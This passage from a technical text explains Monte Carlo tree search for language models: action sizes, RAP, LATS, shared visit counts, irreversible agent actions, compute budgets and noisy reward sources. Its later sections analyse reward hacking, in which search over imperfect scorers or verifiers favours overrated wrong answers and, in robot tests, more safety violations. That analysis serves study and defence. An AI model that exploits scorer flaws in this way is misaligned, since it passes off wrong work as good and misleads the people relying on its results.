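An action can also rewrite a whole draft. Every node then holds a complete answer, and its children are revisions of it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that such a tree organises candidate answers rather than the steps of writing one. Drafts are easy to score if the task has a test for finished answers, but each revision requires generating a full answer, and the score doesn't show which part is wrong.

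An agent is a language model that acts through software, and the natural choice of action for it is a tool call, such as a search query, a command or a mouse click. The tool's response becomes part of the next state. It often shows whether the agent is making progress, but running the tool takes time and may have effects outside the search tree.

| Action | Choices in each state | Depth of the tree | Cost of one action | What a program can score |
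|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Often over 100,000 | Hundreds or thousands | One token | Very little before the end |
| Reasoning step | Unlimited | About 8 to 20 in mathematics | A sentence or more | Each step roughly, and the final answer |
| Whole draft | Unlimited | Number of revisions | A complete answer | Every draft |
| Tool call | A fixed list or unlimited | Number of calls the task needs | Some text, plus running the tool | The tool's response, and the final result |

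Smaller actions let the search correct an answer more precisely, but they make the tree larger, so the search takes more computation. The usual compromise is to treat each reasoning step as one action in mathematics, and each whole draft as one action for short programs that come with tests.

The size of an action doesn't have to be fixed. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, use the model's uncertainty to decide where one action ends and the next begins. After each tool response, their program measures entropy, which is how evenly the model spreads its probabilities across possible tokens, over the next 16 tokens. It starts a new node only if the entropy is more than twice the average for the earlier text. The tree therefore branches where the model is uncertain, and routine passages stay in one piece.

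### A model as its own simulator

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, gave one language model two jobs. With one prompt it proposes actions, and with another it predicts the state that follows, which replaces the missing simulator. Their method, RAP, keeps the four phases of MCTS but changes what happens in them:

- Selection uses the UCT formula.
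- Expansion samples several actions from the model and asks it to predict the result of each. This adds several children at once.
- Evaluation continues to the end of the task. At each step the model suggests several actions, and the program takes the one with the highest immediate reward.
- Backup combines the rewards of the steps along the path.

Random rollouts, which worked in Go, are useless here because random tokens are gibberish. The model has to write the rollouts as well, which takes a lot of computation. During rollouts, RAP therefore leaves out the parts of the reward that take the most computation.

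Hao and colleagues tested RAP on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of up to five blocks. A state describes the stacks, and an action moves a block. The reward combines the model's probability for the move with the number of goal conditions that the new state meets. They compared RAP with chain of thought, in which the model writes out its steps in a single pass. Both methods used LLaMA-33B, a fairly weak model by later standards.

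| Method | 2-step puzzles | 4-step puzzles | 6-step puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| Chain of thought, at least one success in 10 tries | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| RAP, 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

The difference is large, but RAP, unlike the plain model, had a program that listed the legal moves in each state and a reward that measured progress towards the goal. Hao and colleagues put the search space of the 6-step puzzles at up to 5⁶, or 15,625 sequences, few enough for an ordinary program to check them all. The experiment is good evidence that search can correct a model's first answer when the states and rewards are reliable.

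The gain was much smaller when the actions were open-ended. For school mathematics problems, an action in RAP is a sub-question and the state holds the values found so far. With 10 iterations, RAP solved 48.6%, while a majority vote among 10 independent chains of thought solved 46.8%. Each RAP iteration takes several model calls, so the two methods did not use the same amount of computing.

### Probabilities as priors

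Hao and colleagues note that the model's probability for an action can also serve as a prior, as in PUCT. But the probability of a text step is the product of its token probabilities, so longer steps tend to get lower priors. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token step has a prior of 0.12, and a 40-token version of the same idea has a prior of 0.015. Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead gives 0.9 for both.

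Sampling also makes part of the prior redundant. If the children are sampled from the model's probabilities, likely steps are already more likely to enter the tree, and the prior in PUCT then raises their priority again.

If the task provides a list of legal actions, the program can get a probability for each one from the model. Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu (2025), in *LLM-First Search*, did this for PUCT on two number puzzles, Countdown and Sudoku. They tried exploration constants of 0.5, 1 and 2.5, and 0.5 did best overall.

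### Written feedback

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which uses a real environment instead of the predictions that RAP uses. The program carries out each action, and the environment's response becomes part of the state. Expansion samples five actions, and the model scores each new state after receiving the response.

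LATS also adds a phase to ordinary MCTS. After a failed attempt, the model reads the whole attempt and its reward, then writes a note about what went wrong and what to try instead. Later iterations include these notes in the prompts for choosing and scoring actions. The notes can therefore improve the next attempt in a different branch, whereas a numerical reward can only steer the search away from a branch.

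Zhou and colleagues tested the notes on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. LATS answered 63% correctly with the notes and 58% without them. The test had only 100 questions, so the five-question difference could easily be due to chance. Both scores are also higher than a user could expect, because the program received feedback from the environment on whether each answer was correct. In an online shopping task, the notes were often too general to help.

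The notes also violate the assumption that a state contains everything that affects later choices, because they come from other branches and change during the search. The same node can therefore produce different actions at iteration 5 and iteration 40, even though its text has not changed. This adds a source of drift beyond the one Kocsis and Szepesvári had to allow for.

For short programming problems, LATS makes every action a complete program. It needs no rollout because it can run each draft immediately. The reward is the share of model-written tests that the draft passes. With five drafts in each of eight iterations, LATS solved 83.8% of a set of 164 problems using GPT-3.5. Reflexion, an earlier method that revises one solution using written notes but builds no tree, solved 68.1%. With the stronger GPT-4, LATS solved 92.7% and Reflexion 91.0%, a difference of about three problems.

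### An action list with no end

UCB1 has to try every action once, which is impossible when the list of actions is endless. RAP and LATS therefore sample a fixed number of children and search only among those, as Sampled MuZero does. If there is one good step and each sample has a 5% chance of producing it, five samples include it only 23% of the time and ten samples 40%.

Sampling more children per node takes more compute but can improve results. On HotPotQA, LATS scored 58% with three children per node, 63% with five and 65% with ten. The best number depends on the node, since a routine calculation needs only one continuation while choosing a proof strategy may need many.

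Progressive widening lets the number of children grow with the number of visits, but its schedule doesn't depend on the results. In *Wider or Deeper?*, Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025) make widening a choice within the search itself, using a method called adaptive branching tree search (AB-MCTS). As Herr and colleagues describe it, every node has one extra child, the "GEN-node". When the search selects this child, the model writes a new branch from the parent; otherwise, the search goes deeper.

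This choice requires an estimate of what an unseen branch would be worth. Suppose a node has three independent drafts that pass 20%, 30% and 70% of the tests. Leaving ties aside, a fourth draft has a one-in-four chance of being the best so far. After nine drafts, the chance for the tenth is one in ten, so each new draft is less likely to improve on the best. The value of going deeper depends on how much revisions improve a draft. If two revisions of the 70% draft also passed 70%, a new draft is probably the better choice, but if they passed 80% and 90%, the search should continue down that branch.

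A formula can also set the number of children when a node enters the tree. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLIDE*, calculate

1 + 3H(1 − R²)

and round the result. H measures how uncertain the model was while writing the step, compared with its other recent steps, and R is the step's reward. Both lie between 0 and 1. An uncertain step with a low reward (H = 0.9, R = 0.3) gets 3.5 children before rounding. If its reward is 0.9, it gets 1.5, because the branch already looks good.

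GLIDE answered 73% of its HotPotQA questions, while an earlier system with the same three models and a fixed width of four answered 59%. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the figures were 54% and 43%. GLIDE also changed how the search scores steps, so these results don't show how much the variable width contributed.

Herr and colleagues go further and remove the selection formula. At each step, their program prompts the model to choose whether to continue or try something else. If the model chooses to try something else, the program goes to the unused action with the highest estimated value. This did better than MCTS on the harder versions of their puzzles. The method has no exploration constant to tune, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will eventually return to a neglected branch.

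### Different words for the same idea

Five samples from a model are often versions of the same idea. If the model takes one approach 80% of the time, there is a 33% chance that all five samples take it. Even when one sample takes a different approach, UCT treats the other four children as separate actions, although they are alike.

Zhang and colleagues call the result "count fragmentation". In one example, branches A and B use the same substitution and reach the same quadratic equation, while branch C uses a different method. The search has visited A eight times and B and C once each. UCT gives B and C the same exploration bonus, although the search could already roughly estimate B's value from the eight visits to A.

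Zhang and colleagues calculated the cost of this for a bandit problem. Suppose the options fall into groups, and all options in a group have the same reward distribution. Group i contains mᵢ options and trails the best option by Δᵢ. When UCB1 counts every option separately, its regret after n trials is approximately

2 ln n · Σ mᵢ/Δᵢ,

where the sum runs over the worse groups. If all options in a group share one count in the bonus, the regret is approximately

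2 ln n · Σ 1/Δᵢ.

If every bad idea comes in m versions, counting each version separately multiplies the leading term of the regret by m. UCB1 keeps returning to a worse option until its bonus falls to about the gap Δᵢ, which takes 2 ln n / Δᵢ² trials. Separate counts require that many trials for each version rather than for the group as a whole. Zhang and colleagues proved that the same factor applies to UCT on a fixed tree with exact rewards.

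The theorem assumes that the best option has no duplicates. If the best idea also comes in several versions, counting them separately gives that idea extra visits too, so the harm is smaller. The formula also describes very long runs, but Zhang and colleagues' searches stop after 128 iterations. At that point, with a gap of 0.1, the formula gives 970 trials for a single bad option, more than seven times the whole budget. The theorem explains why duplicates waste effort, but it can't predict how much a short search would gain by removing them.

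### Estimating a count for an idea

To share counts, a program has to recognise that two texts express the same idea. *Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) describes a program that operates a computer and does this with simple rules. Two clicks a couple of pixels apart press the same button, so the program keeps only one. Reasoning steps need a less literal comparison. One earlier method groups similar states with a separate model that turns texts into lists of numbers.

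Zhang and colleagues use the numbers that the language model itself computes while it writes, called hidden representations. They estimate how familiar a representation is with a method called a coin-flipping network:

1. Each time a representation occurs, the program flips 20 coins and records the results as +1 or −1.
2. It trains a small network to predict the coin flips from the representation.
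3. The flips are random, so the best prediction for a representation that has occurred n times is the average of its n results.
4. The square of this average is 1/n on average. Taking the mean over the 20 coins and inverting it gives an estimate of n.

After one occurrence, the prediction is +1 or −1 for each coin, and the estimated count is 1. After four occurrences, the squared predictions average about 0.25, and the estimate is about 4. Because the network gives similar predictions for similar representations, a new wording of a familiar idea starts with a high count. A node's count comes from the least familiar 30% of its tokens, so common phrases don't hide a new idea.

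The search then uses these pseudo-counts in the UCT bonus and keeps ordinary visit counts for averaging rewards. In one geometry problem, two children that continued the same algebra had pseudo-counts of 11.8 and 12.5, and a third that used a different theorem had 8.5. If these are the node's only children, the paper's exploration constant of 2 gives bonuses of 1.09, 1.06 and 1.29, a moderate advantage for the child that used a different theorem.

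To test the counts by themselves, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with their method and then searched with either ordinary counts or pseudo-counts. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics competitions.

| Model | Ordinary counts | Pseudo-counts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.00% | 32.79% | 3.79 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.79% | 66.50% | 2.71 points |

On seven sets of factual questions that required a search tool, two other models gained only 0.58 and 0.45 points on average. The trees for these questions had fewer distinct branches, 1.8 at the first level compared with 4.1 in mathematics, so there was less duplication to correct.

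These gains may have a different cause from the one in the theorem. Zhang and colleagues stop updating the coin-flipping network before the test, so a branch keeps the same pseudo-count however often the search visits it. The bonus therefore rewards ideas that were rare in training, and no evidence passes between branches during the test search. Sharing was weak even while the network was learning. On average, 16 updates on one branch raised the pseudo-counts of branches with the same approach by 5.5% and lowered those of branches with a different approach by 3.2%. The results are good evidence that favouring unusual ideas helps in mathematics, but they don't directly test shared counts.

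### When the program cannot go back

MCTS starts every iteration from the root and often returns to an earlier state. With plain text this is easy, because the program can give the model the earlier text again. Zhou and colleagues list this ease as a reason tree search suits language models. They also list the need to return to earlier states as one of the two main limitations of LATS, because many environments don't allow it. For example, an agent cannot take back an email, and deleting a file in one branch removes it from all the others.

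One solution is to save a copy of the environment at every node. This works well for a programming agent whose files are all in one folder. A whole computer is harder to copy, and an outside website cannot be copied.

The program can also reset the environment and repeat the actions that led to the node. For a node eight actions deep, 20 visits require 160 repeated actions. This method assumes that the same actions always have the same results, but an advertisement that moves a button can put the search in the wrong state. If each action works as before 98% of the time, all eight do so only 85% of the time.

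Finally, the program can search with predicted states, as RAP does, and carry out only the action it chooses. Nothing irreversible happens during the search, but prediction errors build up. If the model predicts each new state correctly 95% of the time, all eight predictions in an eight-step plan are correct about 66% of the time. Searching again after every real action limits this buildup, since each new search starts from an observed state.

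Agent Alpha uses tree search in a setting where the program can restore earlier states. Tang and colleagues tested it on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs such as web browsers and image editors. Each node represents a state of the computer, and the search runs for up to 20 iterations with up to five children per node. Using GPT-5.2, Agent Alpha completed 77% of the tasks. The best earlier system in the comparison completed 73% by choosing among ten full attempts, and humans complete about 72%.

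With the smaller GPT-5-mini, Agent Alpha completed 64% of tasks, and an earlier system that chose among three attempts completed 54%. But Agent Alpha averaged 1,117 seconds per completed task and the earlier system averaged 313, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation.

When Tang and colleagues backed up the average value instead of the highest, changing only this rule, success with GPT-5-mini fell from 64% to 45%. An agent needs only one successful sequence, as in SameGame, but a single wrong click can ruin a good plan and lower its average. With only 20 iterations, the average also has little time to recover from bad early samples. In Go programs, by contrast, the maximum was a poor estimate at low visit counts. Its advantage here depends on fairly reliable scores.

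For long tasks, Agent Alpha groups up to five clicks or keystrokes into one action, which makes the tree shallower. Groups of seven did worse, probably because the agent commits to too many steps before it sees a result. Errors in restoring earlier states remained one of the three main causes of failure. On a user's own computer, such errors could do lasting damage, so the search should exclude actions like payments and deletions.

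### The price of an iteration

A Go program can play a random game in a fraction of a millisecond, but every iteration of a text search needs at least one call to a large model. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary MCTS with Qwen3-4B generated 81 million tokens on 60 competition problems, or 1.35 million per problem. The limit was 128 iterations per problem, so each iteration took at least 10,500 tokens on average.

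MoGo ran 70,000 iterations for a single move in the tests with improved rollouts. The same number of iterations on one mathematics problem would use 735 million tokens, at 10,500 tokens per iteration. Zhang and colleagues' search took about 267 seconds per problem on two graphics processors, and at the same rate 70,000 iterations would take about 41 hours. Typical text searches are far smaller. Wei and colleagues give ranges of 16 to 128 rollouts for mathematics, 16 to 64 for programming and 20 to 50 for agents.

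A user can work out the number of iterations in advance. Suppose the budget is 100,000 generated tokens, a reasoning step takes 80 tokens, and each expansion samples five steps. If the rollout takes ten more steps, one iteration costs

5 × 80 + 10 × 80 = 1,200 tokens,

and the budget covers 83 iterations. Replacing the rollout with a short written score of 20 tokens for each new step reduces the cost to 500 tokens and allows 200 iterations. The same budget would also pay for about 100 complete answers of 1,000 tokens, which is the natural comparison for any tree search.

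Generating tokens is only part of the computation, because a model also has to read the text it continues or scores. Wei and colleagues estimate a model's arithmetic operations as 2PT, where P is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, writing the 1,200 tokens above takes about 17 trillion operations. If a scoring model of the same size reads 500 tokens for each of the five new steps, it needs another 35 trillion, so scoring can take more computation than writing. The five texts are mostly identical, though, and a program that stores the calculations for the shared part avoids repeating them.

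Running several calls at once saves time but not tokens. Processing actions in parallel made Agent Alpha 4.4 times as fast. Parallelism is limited because selection depends on the results of earlier iterations, and there would be none to use if all 83 iterations started together.

With so few iterations, UCB1's standard bonus again outweighs the rewards, so the search needs a smaller exploration constant. Even then, it has only a few scores for each branch. If 83 iterations divide evenly among five children at each node, each child of the root gets about 17 visits and each grandchild about three.

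## Scoring text when the reward is noisy or wrong

A text search has so few scores for each branch that it depends heavily on their accuracy. The rules of Go determine who has won, but the designer of a text search has to choose a source of reward, and nearly every source is sometimes wrong.

### Five sources of reward

The best source of reward is an exact test of the finished answer, such as Lean's check of a proof. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that tests of computer programs are less thorough than proof checkers and can pass a faulty program or reject a correct one.

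If there is no test but the question has one short answer, a program can generate many answers and take the most common one, a method called majority voting or self-consistency. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this helps when the right answer is unique and many lines of reasoning lead to it. But the model's most common answer may be wrong. If 30% of the samples end in the right answer and 40% in the same wrong one, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to choose the wrong one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, right answers to many mathematics problems appeared only occasionally among 10,000 samples, so a vote would be unlikely to choose them.

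A program can score an unfinished answer by running rollouts from it and counting how many end in an answer that passes a test. This takes a lot of compute and only works when the final answer can be checked.

A process reward model avoids the rollouts by reading the unfinished answer and scoring its latest step. An outcome reward model scores only complete answers. The last option is to prompt a language model as a judge. The judge can be the same model that wrote the text, and it can score anything, including essays and research plans.

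| Source of reward | Where it works | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test | Proofs, puzzles, programs | Program tests that miss a bug |
| Agreement among answers | Questions with one short answer | The most common answer is wrong |
| Rollouts | Unfinished answers with a checkable end | Too few rollouts |
| Process reward model | Step-by-step work like its training data | Misjudged steps, especially on unfamiliar problems |
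| Language model as judge | Any text | Preferences unrelated to quality |

In *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026), every search method tested did substantially worse when Llama-3.1-8B scored its own output than when a specialised process reward model scored it.

A trained scorer is not always better. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran MCTS with the stronger model, Qwen3-32B, on 500 competition problems. The model solved 88% when the reward was its own confidence in its text and 84% when the reward came from a process reward model. The confidence version used almost five times as many tokens, which may explain the difference.

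### Labelling steps with rollouts

A process reward model has to learn from examples of good and bad steps. The first large collection, PRM800K, came from human annotators, and *StepWiser* (2025) calls that approach generally infeasible for larger and harder collections. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with rollouts:

1. Take a problem with a known answer and a solution divided into steps.
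2. After each step, have a language model finish the solution eight times.
3. Compare the eight final answers with the known one.
4. Label the step with the share of right answers (a soft label), or with 1 if at least one is right and 0 otherwise (a hard label).
5. Train a model to predict the label from the problem and the text up to that step.

If three of the eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The trained model can score steps in new problems without an answer key.

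Wang, Li and colleagues tested the process reward model by using it to choose among 256 solutions that LLaMA2-70B wrote for each of 500 competition problems. Majority voting got 39.4% right, an outcome reward model 40.4%, and the process reward model 44.5%. Adding up its scores for all solutions with the same final answer, which combines scoring with voting, got 45.2%.

The labels measure whether a step can lead to the right answer, and a wrong step sometimes does. A solution might claim that every odd number is prime but use the claim only for 7. A later step can also correct an earlier error, or two errors can cancel out. Conversely, a correct step in a hard problem can get a label of 0 because all eight continuations go wrong.

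Suppose continuations after a wrong step still reach the right answer 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the wrong step usually gets a hard label of 1. A correct step with the same 10% success rate has a 43% chance of being labeled 0. The label cannot distinguish the two steps because it depends only on the success rate.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared three kinds of labels and tested each trained model in two ways. In one test, the model had to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. The table gives the F1 score for this test, which is high only if the model does well on both flawed and correct solutions. In the other, the model had to choose the best of eight solutions, and only the final answer counted.

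| Source of labels | Training solutions | Finding errors (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, although it had the least data. On the hardest problems, it found the first error in 30% of flawed solutions and accepted 86% of correct ones, compared with 12% and 54% for the model trained on rollouts. The order reverses in the last column, but those differences are small, and a majority vote among the eight solutions scored 66.2%. That test scores only the final answer, so a model is not penalized for accepting bad reasoning that reaches the right one.

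As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which rollouts and a model judge agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of the data. The model trained on this subset was much better at finding errors than the one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as the one trained on all the judge's labels.

In UCT, Q(s, a) should estimate the chance of reaching a right answer, so rollout labels suit a search that needs only a right final answer. They are unsuitable when the reasoning itself has to be correct, as in a proof written in ordinary language. The labels also depend on the model that wrote the continuations, and a stronger model might succeed from steps where that one failed.

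### Random error

Random error changes each time the program scores the same text. A rollout can succeed by luck, and a judge that samples its reasoning can give the same text a different score on a second run. Averaging n independent scores divides the standard deviation of this error by √n.

Small differences between branches take many scores to detect. Suppose one branch leads to a right answer 50% of the time and another 55%. With n rollouts each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about √(0.5/n). The better branch has the higher average about 61% of the time after 17 rollouts each, 76% after 100, and 95% after about 540. At 800 tokens per rollout, reaching 95% would take over 860,000 tokens for this one comparison. If the branches succeeded 50% and 80% of the time, reaching 95% would take only about 12 rollouts each, so a small search can reliably detect only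 large differences.

Choosing the answer with the highest score favors answers whose scores are too high by chance. The same bias makes the maximum a poor backup rule for noisy results. Suppose 100 answers all deserve a score of 0.60, and each score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of the 100 errors averages 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.25, so the winner scores about 0.85 although it is no better than the rest. The average inflation is 0.15 with 10 answers and 0.32 with 1,000.

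If the answers do differ, picking the highest-scoring one improves quality, but by less than the scores suggest. Suppose true quality varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then scores about 0.28 above the average, but its true quality is only about 0.06 above the average. Scoring that answer again, with fresh random errors, would give the true gain on average.

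### Systematic error

Scoring the same text repeatedly does not reduce systematic error. If a judge overrates confident wording, averaging 100 of its scores reduces random noise, but confidently worded text still scores too high.

Similar texts can share scoring errors, which matters in a tree because all the answers below a node begin with the same text. Huang and colleagues compared continuations of the same unfinished answer and found that most pairs scored above 0.95 on a similarity scale where 1 means practically the same meaning. A scorer that gives one text the wrong reward will probably do the same for a near copy, though the experiment did not measure reward errors.

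If the errors in m scores have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with each other, their average has a standard error of

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

If each score has a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging 20 independent scores reduces the standard error to 0.022. If the scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the standard error is still 0.095, but UCT's exploration bonus shrinks as much as it would for 20 independent scores.

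### Wrong answers that pass

A pass/fail verifier can also pass wrong answers. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and the verifier passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it passes 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones. Only 100 of the 595 accepted answers, or about 17%, are right, and generating more answers would not change this percentage.

The percentage of accepted answers that are right depends on the difficulty of the problem. With the same verifier, 95% of accepted answers are right if the model gets half of its answers right, but only 2% if it gets one in a thousand right. An imperfect verifier's acceptance is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where search is most attractive.

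In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) generated programs for two sets of short programming tasks until one passed the original tests, then checked it with a much larger hidden set of tests. Weaker models wrote a higher proportion of programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

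They also calculated the best number of attempts when a correct program earns 1 point and a faulty one that passes loses a fixed number of points. It was often below 10, even with no penalty for using more computation. On easy tasks, a program passes within the first few attempts, so programs that pass later come mostly from hard tasks and are more often faulty. If the penalty for a faulty program exceeds the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts can be zero. In the 17% example, using an accepted answer is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is less than about a fifth of the reward for a right answer.

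These experiments used tests written by people. LATS used tests written by the language model, and a model that misunderstands a task may repeat the misunderstanding in its tests. Stroebl and colleagues leave open how their results would change with model-written tests.

### Why search is more exposed

Choosing among more answers makes it more likely that a scorer's rare mistake decides the result. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right and score 0.8, while 79% are wrong and score 0.5. The remaining 1% are wrong but overrated, scoring 0.95. Best-of-N then picks a right answer only if the sample contains at least one right answer and no overrated one, which happens with probability 0.99^N − 0.79^N.

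| Answers generated | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking a right answer | 20% | 81% | 37% | Under 1% |

The winner's average score keeps rising with N, while accuracy first rises and then collapses. This is over-optimisation, also called reward hacking.

In best-of-N, the score only affects which finished answer the program keeps, so overrated answers remain 1% of what the model writes. Tree search can increase that share because the score also affects what the model writes next. If a step is scored too high, the selection rule directs more iterations to its branch, and every continuation there contains the overrated step.

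A search also selects more often than a method that only chooses among complete answers, so random errors can inflate its scores more. Suppose answers have ten steps, all steps are equally good, and each step's score has a random error of 0.1. If a program writes five complete answers and keeps the one with the highest average step score, that average is inflated by about 0.04. Choosing the highest-scoring of five candidates at every step inflates the average by about 0.12, though both methods generate 50 steps.

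A score that is too low can end a good line of reasoning early. UCT never rules out a branch permanently, but in a search of 80 iterations, a branch with a bad first score may not get another visit.

### Experiments with imperfect scorers

Most of the direct evidence comes from beam search, which is simpler than MCTS. At each step, beam search keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring unfinished answers, extends them and permanently discards the rest.

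*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared verifier-guided search with repeated sampling, which writes independent answers without scoring them. A problem counted as solved if at least one of the finished answers was right. On school mathematics problems, search guided by a process reward model led by more than 20 points when each method produced one answer. With 16 answers each, it was behind, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On competition problems, it trailed by nearly 30 points with 32 answers.

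To find the cause, Yu and colleagues looked at failed searches guided by a related scorer, which predicts the chance of a right final answer. They ran rollouts from the discarded candidates to see which could still have succeeded. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search generated at least one promising unfinished answer at every step but at some step discarded all the promising ones. Search did worst on hard and unfamiliar problems. With 32 answers, it trailed by 24 points on the hardest level of the competition problems, and by 33 points when training excluded that level.

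The comparison makes repeated sampling look better than it is, because a user without an answer key still has to find the right answer among the 32. But it shows that a scorer can remove good answers faster than it finds them.

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) compared two scorers using the same search. They ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the model that wrote it, and the other was the process reward model from *Math-Shepherd*. For the reward model, the table shows accuracy without selection and with the widest search, which chose among 16 candidates at each step. For perplexity, it shows the change in accuracy over the same range.

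| Model | Reward model, no selection | Reward model, widest search | Change with perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 42.3% | 51.2% | −3.9 points |
| Llama | 59.2% | 65.4% | −5.4 points |
| Qwen | 71.7% | 75.1% | About 0 |

The better scorer clearly helps, but it is less certain that perplexity hurts, because the drop for Llama is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

Dalal and colleagues explain the results by selection inflation. If one candidate is right and better than the others by Δ, and the scores have a random error of σ, they estimate that search stops helping beyond

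1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

candidates. This gives about 3 candidates if Δ equals σ, 8 if Δ is twice σ, and 91 if it is three times σ. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows a much wider search.

The formula assumes exactly one right candidate however many the program generates, so every additional candidate is wrong. In practice, more samples usually include more right answers. If the share of right answers stays constant and the scoring errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large for right and wrong answers, the errors make selection inefficient, but the highest-scoring answer still becomes more likely to be right as candidates are added. If accuracy falls instead, the scorer probably overrates certain wrong answers, as in the 1% example.

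*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this directly in robot control, using models that turn images and instructions into movements and a verifier that simulates the candidate actions. More candidates led to more tasks completed safely when the verifier was perfect. After errors were added to the simulation, more candidates widened the gap between predicted and true reward, which could erase the gains and cause more safety violations.

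More scoring can still be worthwhile when an answer is much easier to check than to find. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) tested this on difficult web research questions. Voting among 32 attempts instead of 8 raised accuracy from about 10% to 15.2% but took about 370 more tool calls. Adding a verifier raised accuracy faster than giving the searching agent more computation.

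### Work without an answer key

Research plans and essays have no answer key. The usual substitute is to measure how often a judge agrees with experts, although experts disagree with each other.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. A language model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

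Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst 41%. With only 92 pairs, each result is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Repeating a judgment and taking the majority vote reduces random errors. A judge with an independent 60% chance of being right on each attempt, for every pair, would be right 85% of the time by majority vote over 25 attempts. But Baig and colleagues found systematic errors. The models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions told them not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but 60% overall. This implies only about four correct choices on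 the other 18 pairs, where guessing would get about nine. Taking more votes from the same judge would make these errors more consistent.

Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but did not reliably help the other models.

The researchers' choices are only a guide to which project would succeed. Before discussion and filtering, they agreed with each other just 53% of the time. A reader commenting on *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

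Other tests of research judgment gave similar results. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, asked eleven leading models to sort management research ideas into four levels of quality, and they barely did better than chance. Training on journals' publication decisions improved their judgment considerably. A model trained this way better predicts what journals accept, but a search using it might exploit the journals' preferences. *TastyBench* also found models poor at predicting how quickly papers gain citations, though its creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure of quality.

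A search over research proposals with current judges would therefore mostly optimise for the judges' preferences. Models can still be useful for generating a varied set of proposals for people to choose from.

### Reducing the damage

Combining several scorers into an ensemble reduces the errors they do not share. Three copies of one model with different prompts will share many errors, while a program test, a reward model and a judge model from another developer will probably share fewer. Wei and colleagues describe AlphaLLM, which uses a weighted sum of a predicted value, a score for the step and a score for the outcome. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. A search can still find answers that all the scorers overrate.

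When an ensemble of scorers disagrees about an answer, a search can lower that answer's score. Suppose three scorers give one answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and all give another 0.7. Both average 0.7, but the second is the safer choice, and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from each average ranks it higher. UCB1 instead rewards uncertainty due to few visits. More visits reduce that uncertainty but do not settle a disagreement between fixed scorers, so a search can sensibly combine a bonus for few visits with a deduction for disagreement.

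A milder form of this caution is to choose at random, with higher-scoring options more likely to be chosen, much as in Boltzmann exploration. In the robot experiments, this helped under some conditions, but not against every kind of verifier error.

Comparing two answers side by side doesn't require a consistent scale. A judge that scores everything between 7 and 8 out of 10 may still clearly favor one of two drafts. Because the order of the answers can affect the judgment, the program should ask in both orders and average the results. Comparing every pair of five drafts this way takes 20 calls, while scoring each draft separately takes five. The benefit was small in the one direct comparison here, where Fable 5 scored 60% on *TASTE* when it compared proposals and 58% when it scored them separately.

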